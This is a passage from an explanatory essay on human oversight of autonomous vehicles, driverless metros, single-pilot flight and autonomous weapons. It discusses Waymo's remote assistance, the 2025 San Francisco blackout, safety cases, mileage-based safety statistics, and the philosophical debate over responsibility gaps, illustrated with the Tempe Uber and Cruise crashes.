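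In this arrangement the software drives, but the assistant sometimes makes the decision. If a car won't enter an intersection until she confirms that it may, she decides whether it goes, and for that decision she is in the loop even though she never touches the controls. If the software prompts her to check whether a school bus has its lights on and she wrongly answers no, the car may drive past the bus because of her mistake. Waymo can truthfully say that its software was driving, but that would leave out much of why the car moved.

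In February 2026 Waymo stated that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time, some of them in the Philippines, for about 3,000 cars. With about 43 cars each, assistants can't watch every car at once, so they learn of a problem only if a car sends a request or somebody reports it.

If the software fails to recognise a construction zone, nothing prompts the car to request help from the remote assistant. Waymo's June update was meant to bring in remote help once a car was inside a freeway construction zone. This is useful, but the help comes only after the car has passed the cones.

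Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Nusca that companies would earn more trust if they were open about such limits. An empty seat suggests to passengers that nobody else is involved. Reimer also thinks people expect a robot to be far safer than a human driver, so a car that is only somewhat safer may disappoint them.

### Tesla's monitors

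Tesla removed its drivers more gradually. When it opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat of every car as a safety monitor. Monitors could stop the car but had no steering wheel or pedals in front of them. Tesla later moved them into the driver's seat for freeway trips. In the San Francisco Bay Area, employees sat in the driver's seat throughout 2025, so those cars still had human drivers supervising the software.

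In January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides in Austin with no employee in the car. It has since launched the Cybercab there, a two-seater designed without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an investigation one day after the launch, according to the Los Angeles Times.

A monitor in the passenger seat has advantages over a remote assistant. He looks after one car instead of 43, sees the road directly, and doesn't have to wait for a request. If a car drove towards a row of cones, he could stop it before it got there. But he can't steer out of danger, and stopping in a fast lane may create another hazard. He also has the dull job Bainbridge warned about, with long stretches in which nothing happens.

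Tesla also has remote staff. A late 2024 job advertisement for its "teleoperation" team said the company needed to be able to access and control its cars and robots remotely. Controlling a car this way goes beyond remote assistance, because the remote worker takes over the steering and becomes the car's operator until she hands control back.

If a monitor in the car prevents a crash, the published record shows no crash, and an outsider can't tell what the car would have done alone. Waymo used simulations to try to work out what would have happened if its own safety drivers had not intervened. Without a similar analysis from Tesla, the miles its cars drove with monitors on board are fairly weak evidence of how safe the cars are without them.

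### The night San Francisco lost power

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. In California, drivers must treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign and take turns to go.

Waymo's software already had this rule. But it sometimes sent a request for confirmation before crossing, a precaution from the early days of the service, when there were few cars and dark traffic lights were rare. On that Saturday, many cars met dark lights at the same time. The requests came in faster than the assistants could answer them, and cars stood waiting at intersections. Some of them blocked streets that the outage had already jammed. Waymo suspended its service in the city that evening and resumed it the next day.

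Most crossings went well. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It blamed the delays on a spike in confirmation requests, and announced an update that would give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross more decisively.

Arithmetic shows how a staff that copes on ordinary days can fail so badly. Waymo hasn't published its request rates, so the ones here are assumptions. If each of 70 assistants can answer two requests a minute, together they can answer 140. On an ordinary day, 3,000 cars that each send a request every half-hour produce 100 a minute. If the cars run into trouble independently of one another, that number will usually vary by about ten either way (the square root of 100) and almost never reach 140, so the staff seems more than sufficient.

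If the lights go out and 1,000 cars in one city each send a request every two minutes, the assistants receive 500 requests a minute but can still answer only 140.

The queue eventually stops growing, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request. If each car drives for two minutes after an answer before it needs the next, then 140 answers a minute can keep only 280 cars moving (140 × 2). The other 720 are standing still, and each waits about five minutes for its answer.

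The ordinary calculation fails because it assumes that the cars need help at different times. A blackout gives them all the same problem at once, as would an earthquake, a flood or a faulty software update. In each case, the assistants would get the most requests when stopped cars were most likely to be in somebody's way.

The human check became the point of failure. The cars could apply the rule for dark signals, but they stood still while waiting for a human to approve it. This case fits the dilemma Albrecht and colleagues describe, in which a person who must approve a machine's decisions either delays the system or approves its choices without scrutiny. In San Francisco, the delay was long enough to stop traffic.

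Whether the check was worth keeping depends on how often cars would have made mistakes without it. Suppose they would have made a mistake at one crossing in 100,000, and the assistants would have caught half of those mistakes. Over that day's 7,000 crossings, the check would have prevented 0.035 mistakes while blocking streets in an emergency. If the rate were one in 1,000, it would have prevented 3.5 mistakes, some of which might have hurt people. Waymo's decision to rely on the check less suggests that it believes the first rate is closer to the truth, but outsiders can't verify this.

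The opposite lesson is that the service had too few people. On the figures above, 250 assistants could have answered all 500 requests a minute. A company that saves the wages of thousands of drivers could presumably pay for more assistants, or train other employees to help for a few hours in an emergency. Some questions also need a person. During a power cut, police officers may direct traffic by hand. At one such intersection, five months later, a Waymo lost sight of an officer and drove into another vehicle. Software that crosses more decisively could do more harm there.

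Still, hiring alone seems a poor answer. The 180 extra assistants would have little to do on most days, and a larger fleet or a worse disaster would overwhelm them too. Having the cars ask less often would also be enough. If each of the 1,000 cars sent a request every eight minutes instead of every two, the total would be 125 a minute, which the original 70 people could handle. They would then have time for unusual cases, such as the officer in the intersection.

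Emergency services also need to reach a person, and they can't wait in the same queue. California's updated rules require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Local officials will also be able to use a digital boundary to keep the cars out of an emergency area. That would help a fire crew far more than a faster answer at each intersection, but a car already stuck inside the boundary would still have to get out.

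## What has to be in place before the operator can go?

Designers who want to remove the operator can learn from metros and airliners. Some metros have run without drivers since 1981. When a driverless train stops, the signals hold back the trains behind it, and nothing else needs the track. A driverless taxi that stops in the middle of a street, by contrast, may block a fire engine. Airliners still carry two pilots, although the autopilot flies most of each trip.

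### Metros with nobody on board

At the end of 2023, trains ran without staff on 2,279 kilometres of metro line worldwide, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (International Association of Public Transport, UITP, 2025). That was 11% of the world's total metro length and 75% more than three years earlier. Of the 202 cities with a metro, 60 had at least one such line. Riyadh has since opened a driverless network of six lines and 176 kilometres, according to *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros* (Gulf News, 2025).

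These lines run at grade 4, the highest level of automation, which UITP defines as running without any operating staff on board. At grade 0, a person drives by sight, as on a tram in street traffic.

Rails guide a metro train, and it doesn't share its track with cyclists or other road traffic. The signalling system reserves a clear stretch of track in front of it. At 80 km/h, a train that slows by one metre per second every second stops in about 22 seconds and 250 metres, so the system has to keep at least that much track clear. Many lines also have doors along the platform edge that open only when a train is standing behind them, which keeps passengers off the track. The separate track and platform doors prevent much of the danger that a driverless taxi has to avoid using cameras and software.

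Stopping a train can leave its passengers in danger. If a train catches fire in a tunnel, they are usually better off if it reaches the next station, and if it can't, somebody has to lead them out. Driverless metros therefore still employ staff in control rooms and others who can walk to a stranded train.

UITP, which represents the industry, states that these metros carry millions of passengers safely every day, but its 2023 figures cover kilometres and passengers, not accidents. In June 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama, on an elevated line that works in much the same way, left its terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen passengers. A wire that carried the direction signal to the motors had broken, and the motors kept to the direction of the previous run. In May 2021 a member of staff driving an empty train by hand on a driverless line in Kuala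 Lumpur went the wrong way and hit a passenger train, injuring about 200 people. Two accidents can't show whether metros are safer with or without drivers, and new driverless lines also tend to have newer signals and platform doors, which would make them safer even with drivers.

Engineers now want to use grade 4 outside closed tracks. Europe's Rail's *From Urban Rail Perspective* (2026) gives 2030 as the target for this, for trams as well as main lines. A tram on a street has to detect pedestrians just as a taxi does, but it can't steer around them.

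### Why airliners keep two pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during part of the cruise while the other flies alone, so that long flights need fewer pilots. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, commissioned a study of the idea, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) asked whether this arrangement could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls throughout.

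The project's researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed people in the industry and surveyed European pilots. They also ran two simulator experiments, one on sleepiness and boredom and one on how crews handle failures. In these experiments the second pilot was away for 150 minutes at a time, including time to wake up and take a briefing. Rutten and colleagues then compared how a lone pilot and a pair would cope with situations ranging from a routine radio call to a hijack.

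They concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The hazards they named were mostly ordinary human ones:

- The lone pilot may collapse. In an older simulation, a colleague noticed a subtle incapacitation after 90 seconds on average, and Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could match a colleague's judgement.
- The lone pilot may doze off. In the experiment on sleepiness, 80% of crews reported high levels of fatigue during the solo stretch, and several pilots believed that they had briefly fallen asleep.
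- The resting pilot may be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to put on a mask.
- Nobody checks the lone pilot's decisions. One pilot in the simulator chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only when the second pilot came back.
- The lone pilot can't leave the seat, but healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average.

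Some of the evidence was more favourable. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a solo stretch, but few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire broke out. The manufacturers hadn't shared the details of the equipment they planned, so Rutten and colleagues couldn't judge how much it would help. They concluded that nobody had shown flying with one pilot to be as safe as flying with two, which is a weaker claim than saying it is dangerous. That is still enough for a regulator to refuse the change if its proponents have to prove their case. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further, claiming that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. The study doesn't support so general a claim, and IFALPA's members have jobs at stake.

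Removing both pilots would eliminate the problems of pilot fatigue and toilet breaks, but the aircraft would have to make every decision the pilots now make, and it couldn't stop to wait for help. A plan for one pilot has some of the difficulties of both two-pilot and pilotless flight. If the aircraft has to operate on its own for up to 35 minutes whenever the lone pilot collapses, it needs much of the ability of a pilotless airliner, while the airline still pays two pilots.

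### Five conditions

The comparison suggests five conditions for removing an operator, one of which is a bounded operating domain. Walls and platform doors keep a metro train inside its domain, whereas a driverless taxi's software has to detect when it can no longer handle the road ahead. Waymo's cars failed to do this when they drove into closed freeway lanes.

After any likely failure, the system must also keep working long enough to reach a minimal risk condition. If a backup computer fails on average once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails while a taxi takes 30 seconds to pull over is about one in 1.2 million. For an airliner over the ocean that needs two hours to reach a runway, the chance is one in 5,000, or 240 times as high.

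Somebody has to produce evidence that the system is safe enough before release, and the checking has to continue afterwards because that evidence covers only the past. Checking is harder without an operator, because the operator is also a witness. A train driver can report that a signal was hard to see, but an empty taxi that narrowly misses a cyclist may leave only sensor data that no one has a reason to look at.

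Finally, a person must have the power to stop the whole fleet, and stopping it must be safe. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators around the world grounded the type within days, but aircraft already in the air had to fly on until they could land. Staff in a metro's control room can halt every train, but they prefer not to halt them in tunnels. The person with this power also needs enough independence to use it when the company loses money for every hour the fleet is stopped.

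These conditions require more work before and after the machine acts, rather than requiring a person to take part in its individual decisions. Albrecht and colleagues cite the European Commission's ethics guidelines for the same tradeoff: other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over an AI system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

### How many miles are enough?

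The most obvious evidence that a driverless car is safe is a long record of safe driving. If fatal crashes happen at random at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *r*, a company needs a clean record long enough that cars with rate *r* would have had only a 1 − *C* chance of achieving it:

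e^(−*rn*) = 1 − *C*, so *n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

In 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, and

*n* = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance of about 275 million miles. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles come close, but that distance is enough only if the record includes no deaths. With one death, the cars would need about 435 million miles. Even then, the record would show only that they were probably no worse than the average driver.

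Showing that the cars are somewhat better takes far more driving. Over nearly five billion miles, about 54 people would die with human drivers and 43 with cars that are 20% safer. But a count that averages 43 often varies by six or seven either way (the square root of 43), so the cars would have only a 50% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance. If the cars were only 5% safer, they would need 215 billion, because the distance grows roughly with the inverse square of the improvement.

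Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to measure their rates. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results at 95% confidence. The last column also assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any, to show that the rate is no higher | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
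| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The safety record of human drivers also changes. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved. A self-driving car that was safer than the average driver when testing began may no longer be safer when testing ends.

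A software update weakens the proof further, because the old miles belong to a system no longer on the road. Waymo's fleet recently drove about 50 million miles in three months. If it received a major update every three months and each version were judged only on its own miles, even a version with no deaths would show only that its death rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, or five and a half times the human rate. That standard is too strict, since most updates leave most of the software unchanged and are meant to remove faults. But no formula can determine how much the old miles still count, because that depends on what changed.

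Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies cannot prove their cars are safe before release by test-driving alone. They recommended also using other evidence, such as simulations, scenario tests and pilot studies, along with regulations that change as people learn more.

### A safety case in miniature

A *safety case* brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its authors break a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence. Here is a fragment of an invented case for a driverless train. The claim is that a train won't leave the terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, and it rests on three others:

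1. The controller sends the right direction to the motors. *Evidence:* it did so in 100,000 simulated departures.
2. If the motors lose the direction signal, the train stays where it is. *Evidence:* engineers cut the wire on a standing train, and the motors didn't start.
3. If the train moves the wrong way anyway, a separate sensor applies the brakes. *Evidence:* in 50 trials the train stopped within four metres, and the buffers are ten metres away.

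In Yokohama, the train moved off after the wire broke. Cutting that wire in a test could have revealed the problem with no passengers on board.

The argument also needs far less running time than an accident-free record would. Suppose the wire breaks once in 1,000 train-years (a train-year is one train running for one year), and the sensor fails to stop the train once in 1,000 attempts. A train will then hit the buffers in this way about once in a million train-years. On a line with 30 trains, that is one such accident every 33,000 years or so on average. To establish that rate by running trains alone, the company would need about three million train-years without such an accident.

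But the multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If the sensor's signal and the direction signal run through the same cable, a single break disables both signals. The expected rate is then one accident in 1,000 train-years, or about one every 33 years on the 30-train line. A reviewer should therefore look for a shared cable before checking the arithmetic. It helps if the reviewer doesn't work for the company, because people who write a safety case have an incentive to stop looking once the argument seems complete.

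Meeting a list of official standards is no substitute for such an argument. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) pointed out that a driverless car could meet every American federal safety standard of the time and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall". The standards covered the vehicle but not the system that drove it.

### Certification in place of control

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, goes further in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). She proposes replacing the demand for control during use with "meaningful human certification" of autonomous weapons.

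Cummings argues that people in combat often make decisions under the worst conditions. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Humans were in the loop throughout. She thinks human control is most meaningful earlier, when people decide which targets to attack and under what conditions.

Under her proposal, commanders would certify that a target is legitimate and set the conditions for attacking it. The manufacturer and the armed forces would have to prove, in rigorous tests, that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people do in similar circumstances. She would also end American weapons makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

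According to Cummings, the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets. Weapons that would have to find moving targets did not meet it in 2019, because image-recognition software was unreliable with familiar objects in unfamiliar positions, such as a bus on its side. She also conceded that engineers didn't know how to test such systems for errors in unforeseen conditions. So her proposal would have kept these weapons out of use at least for a time, much as a ban would, but the restriction could be lifted with better evidence.

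Certification can fail as well. In 1999 an American bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The bomb went where its operators had sent it, but planners had supplied the wrong coordinates and a review missed the error, so certifying the bomb's accuracy wouldn't have prevented the deaths. The planners made this mistake even though they had more time than the fighter pilots over Iraq.

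Certification is part of meaningful human control on the system reading, as Calvert argued. On the operator reading, the official who certifies a weapon only decides whether it may operate without such control.

### What tests miss

Cummings's concession about unforeseen conditions also applies to civilian systems, because engineers can test only for conditions somebody has thought of. The Yokohama line had carried passengers for almost 30 years before the broken wire sent a train the wrong way. Its clean record didn't rule out a fault that appeared only when a particular part failed.

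Fleets make this problem worse because cars that share software also share its faults, so every taxi in a city may misread a new road sign on the same morning. Shared faults also undermine the mileage calculation, which treats deaths as independent events that occur at a constant rate. Three thousand cars driving through a dry summer build up miles quickly, but those miles don't show how the cars would handle snow.

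Even a system that passed every relevant test may become unsafe as the world around it changes. Cables wear, trees grow in front of signs, and cyclists learn that a driverless car will always give way.

Companies can release a system in stages, report incidents and recall it when something goes wrong, but releasing it to fewer people also makes a fault harder to detect. Suppose a fleet drives 500,000 miles a day and receives an update with a new fault that causes a dangerous error once every 100,000 miles. If every car gets the update at once, the fleet will make about five such errors a day. If only 1% of the cars get it, they will drive 70,000 miles in two weeks, with about a 50% chance of at least one error. If 10% get it, seven errors are likely in two weeks, and the chance of seeing none is less than one in 1,000.

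A staged release has to cover different conditions as well as more cars, because two weeks of trials in June would miss a fault that appears only on ice. A company might add one season, city or type of road at a time. Waymo added freeways late, and its cars still had trouble there.

Incident reports help only if somebody recognises an incident, and recalls help only if the remedy works. Waymo's first remedy for freeway roadworks didn't work. Recalls and restrictions limit how often an error happens again but can't undo the first one, so they protect people much better where the first error is likely to dent a door than where it is likely to crash an airliner.

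EASA has chosen a slower route for aircraft. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends single-pilot flying. EASA expects new cockpit equipment to prove its benefit in normal two-pilot flights first. An instrument that detects when a pilot has collapsed could then be tested with a second pilot there to take over. Engineers could compare how quickly the instrument and the second pilot each detected the collapse, and count false alarms. But pilots very rarely collapse, so a fair comparison would take a great many flights.

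## Who is responsible for harm when nobody was operating?

Testing, staged releases and recalls can make accidents rarer, but driverless taxis will still hurt people occasionally. When a human driver crashes, the police know whom to question first. If the driver's seat was empty, the victim's family may find engineers who tested the car carefully, an official who licensed it, and nobody who made a decision about the person it hit. Whether this leaves a responsibility gap depends partly on what the family wants: someone to blame, an explanation or money.

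### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its best-known form. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. A machine that keeps learning while it works changes its own behaviour, so its makers and users can't predict or control everything it does.
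3. They are therefore not responsible for harm that results from what it has learned.

Matthias argues that the manual for an ordinary machine divides responsibility between its maker and its user. The maker specifies how the machine will behave, and the user who switches it on accepts the results. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. But a manual can't fully describe a machine that changes after it leaves the factory.

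Matthias imagines a rover on Mars that photographs the ground and records how hard each kind of terrain was to cross. One day it steers into a hole. The technician on Earth did not command this, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover relied on data it had gathered on Mars.

Another of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no senior pathologist. An expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but if one were available, he notes, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". Albrecht and colleagues made much the same point about crewless ships and submarines 20 years later.

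His second premise doesn't fit driverless taxis very well. A taxi company can test a fixed version of its software and decide when to replace it, so that its cars don't learn new behavior while driving. The company can then estimate how often errors will happen, even though it can't foresee each one. If its cars make one dangerous error per million miles and drive 50 million miles in three months, it should expect about 50 such errors.

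Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they can't guarantee that a machine won't go wrong. But responsibility doesn't normally require that much foresight. A man who drops bricks from a motorway bridge with his eyes shut can't tell which car he will hit, and nobody would excuse him for that reason. The taxi company also chose to take a risk, though it has a far better reason, which may justify the choice, especially if its cars make the roads safer.

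### Sparrow's war crime

In *Killer Robots* (2007), not to be confused with the Article 36 paper of the same title, Sparrow considers who could be responsible for a robot's war crime. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons.

The programmers may not be responsible if they warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. And if the aircraft learns and chooses for itself, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. An officer who orders an artillery strike answers for shells that land in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepts that the same is true of a commander who uses the weapons of his day. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, he thinks it would be unfair to punish the commander for choices she didn't control. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could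 suffer.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be fully responsible themselves. He also holds that respect for an enemy requires somebody to be answerable for killing him, so armies shouldn't use a weapon if nobody can be answerable for the deaths it causes.

Sparrow's conclusion depends on how independent the machine is. A driverless taxi that misreads a row of cones seems much closer to a stray shell than to a child with a rifle, so by his own reasoning the company that sent it out would be responsible for the harm. Simpson and Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), also reject his conclusion for weapons. They think the main question is whether such weapons distribute the risks of war fairly, which makes regulating the weapons' design a public responsibility.

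### Does an operator close the gap?

Albrecht and colleagues call meaningful human control "the only answer" to responsibility gaps developed so far. By meaningful human control, they mean control by a human operator.

The word "only" was already hard to defend when they wrote this in 2024, because other philosophers had argued that people can take responsibility on themselves, or that there is no responsibility gap to close. Albrecht and colleagues could reply that neither idea identifies someone who can fairly be blamed for a particular decision, but having an operator doesn't always solve that problem either. Even an operator with enough time and skill to judge each decision may be careful and still be wrong, in which case she isn't to blame. At best, her presence ensures that there is someone whose conduct others can examine.

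### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat alone behind the wheel.

The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data and reported its findings in 2019. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then a bicycle, then an unknown object, and kept switching. It discarded her previous positions each time the classification changed, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path. Its designers hadn't accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

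The software determined that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases, because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. After that second, it sounded a warning and began to slow the car, which hit Herzberg at about 39 mph. If the car had braked hard from the start of that second, at an assumed deceleration of 7 m/s², it would have hit her at less than 20 mph. The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, but Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving software was in control.

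Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show, though her lawyers disputed that she was watching it. She looked up about a second before the crash and braked after it. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly. At the car's speed of 44 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs nearly 60 metres to stop, so Vasquez would have had to notice Herzberg about three seconds before the impact to stop in time.

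The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. They also found that Uber's self-driving division had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its safety drivers poorly and done too little to stop them from growing complacent. They attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the staff in each test car from two people to one. The investigators also mentioned Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

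In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of her death.

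### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who built it. Elish named the idea after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

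Vasquez fits this description only partly. She could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, and looking away for so long was a serious fault. But 35 years earlier, Bainbridge had explained why people struggle to keep watching a machine that rarely needs them. Uber gave Vasquez that job anyway and removed the colleague who might have noticed that she wasn't watching. Other people at the company chose the one-second delay and disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, whose failure was by far the easiest to see.

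In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), the engineer David Abbink warns of the same danger to people who own partly automated cars. The article gives the example of Jeremy Banner, who died in Florida in 2019 when his Tesla drove under a lorry's trailer ten seconds after he switched on Autopilot. Abbink says that in simulation studies, people held the driver responsible even when they knew he couldn't reasonably have prevented the crash. If juries think the same way, a company could escape much of the blame by keeping a person in the driver's seat.

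Abbink thinks a person's responsibility should be proportional to their ability and authority to control the system. By that standard, Vasquez deserved some blame, but Uber's managers probably deserved more than they got.

### Does somebody have to be to blame?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. The Tempe investigation gives this some support, because it found several people and organisations at fault even though software was driving. But it doesn't show that somebody will always be at fault.

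Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, don't think there has to be a gap in responsibility. In their view, the harm may be blameless, so nobody escapes blame they deserve. Otherwise, people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. Matthias himself describes a technician losing an ordinary rover in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to reach Mars. He doesn't think anyone is responsible for that loss, and he says that society bears the cost. It isn't clear why the loss of the learning rover should trouble him more.

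Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real problem is a *control gap*, which exists when a machine exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable. They extend the idea in *Artificial agents* (2024), where they suggest four ways to close such a gap. Meaningful human control is one, and the others are safety engineering, social control, and making the machine a moral agent.

The idea of a control gap is useful to regulators because a gap can exist before anyone gets hurt. Uber's car had one on every trip it made with software that couldn't anticipate a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. An inspector who discovered this in 2017 could have taken the car off the road before it killed anyone, without having to decide who was to blame. But someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and some people will die even when a machine stays within that limit.

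Responsibility gaps may sometimes even be welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher considers choices in which every option goes against some important moral consideration. Whoever makes such a choice may be troubled by it for years, and handing it to a machine could spare them. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator might be grateful for that. But someone still has to write the machine's rule, so part of the burden moves to that person. Tempe didn't involve such a choice, because braking for Herzberg would have required very little sacrifice.

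### The duty to explain

Even if nobody is to blame, a grieving family may want to know what happened and hear it from someone who was involved. Kiener, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks people can owe such an answer without being at fault.

In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022), Kiener considers a proposal by Champagne and Tonkens that a military commander should accept blame in advance for whatever her robots do. He objects that blame requires fault, so her agreement can't make her blameworthy if she isn't at fault and isn't needed if she is.

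Kiener argues that a duty to answer is different because people can take it on much as they make a promise. An engineer could say after a crash that she will answer for it, and would then owe the family an explanation and perhaps an apology. He limits this power to people who helped develop or use the system, since the family might feel insulted if a stranger claimed responsibility. But nobody has to volunteer, and a company's lawyers may well advise everyone to keep quiet.

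In his later paper, *AI and Responsibility* (2024), he argues that people owe an answer, whether or not they volunteer, if they caused or contributed to a kind of harm that they had an obligation to guard against. He models this on the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to call it bad luck and drive on. The child's parents can demand that he explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it.

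By this test, a driverless car may leave too many people responsible. In one of Kiener's examples, the software speeds up when it mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road, and the owner has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car wouldn't have crashed without both the software error and the tyres. The developer and the owner each owe an answer, and in a real case so might testers, safety consultants and regulators. Kiener sees a dilemma because the family can't question everyone, but picking one person would be arbitrary. He suggests that a person who volunteers to answer solves part of the problem, since others can then hold her answerable without treating her unfairly. A regulator could go further and make each company name an answerable executive in advance.

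Recent work also puts less emphasis on finding a culprit. In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) argues that AI leaves gaps in accountability and in people's active responsibility, but not in culpability. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes splitting the concept of a responsibility gap in two, separating problems of knowledge about responsibility from mismatches of control.

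Better records would help with the first of these. In Tempe, the car's data let investigators describe the last seconds before the crash to within a fraction of a second, more precisely than any human driver could have from memory. But the data belonged to Uber, and a family might never have seen it without a public investigator's help.

### The duty to pay

Under strict liability, a person or company has to pay for certain kinds of harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. Germany applies such a rule to the keeper of a vehicle, and Britain makes the insurer of a self-driving car pay first. A victim then doesn't have to find out whether anyone made a mistake or which engineer was at fault.

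Strict liability also gives a company a reason to prevent accidents that a court would have excused. Suppose a fleet injures ten people a year, at an average cost of $200,000 each, and better sensors would prevent half of the injuries for $500,000 a year. If the company pays only when it was careless, and a court considers its current sensors good enough, it saves nothing by buying better ones. Under strict liability, it pays $2 million a year with the old sensors and $1.5 million with the new ones, including their cost, so buying them saves it $500,000 a year.

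Kiener opposes strict criminal liability for military commanders, partly because such liability normally falls on those who benefit most from a dangerous activity, and because a conviction for killing innocent people carries a serious stigma. Both objections are weak against making a taxi company pay compensation, because the company profits from the cars and can pay without being accused of a crime. Others would spread the cost among the people who use the technology. Veluwenkamp reports that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin hold the drivers of self-driving cars collectively responsible, which could justify a compulsory tax or insurance. A taxi company would probably spread much of the cost anyway by raising its fares.

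But strict liability can't establish blame, because it applies whether or not anyone was at fault. It doesn't guarantee an explanation either, and may make one less likely. Victims who have to prove carelessness have a reason to demand the company's internal documents. Under strict liability, they only have to prove that the car hit them, so they can take the money and never learn why. Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives more than a year and a half before the investigators published their conclusions.

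### Does an empty seat widen the gap?

In October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over and stopped. It then began to pull over, normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, and dragged her about six metres.

The Cruise taxi had no safety driver to blame. California suspended the company's permits, its chief executive resigned, and it reportedly paid the woman millions of dollars. Cruise also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to NHTSA that left out the dragging, not for causing the injury.

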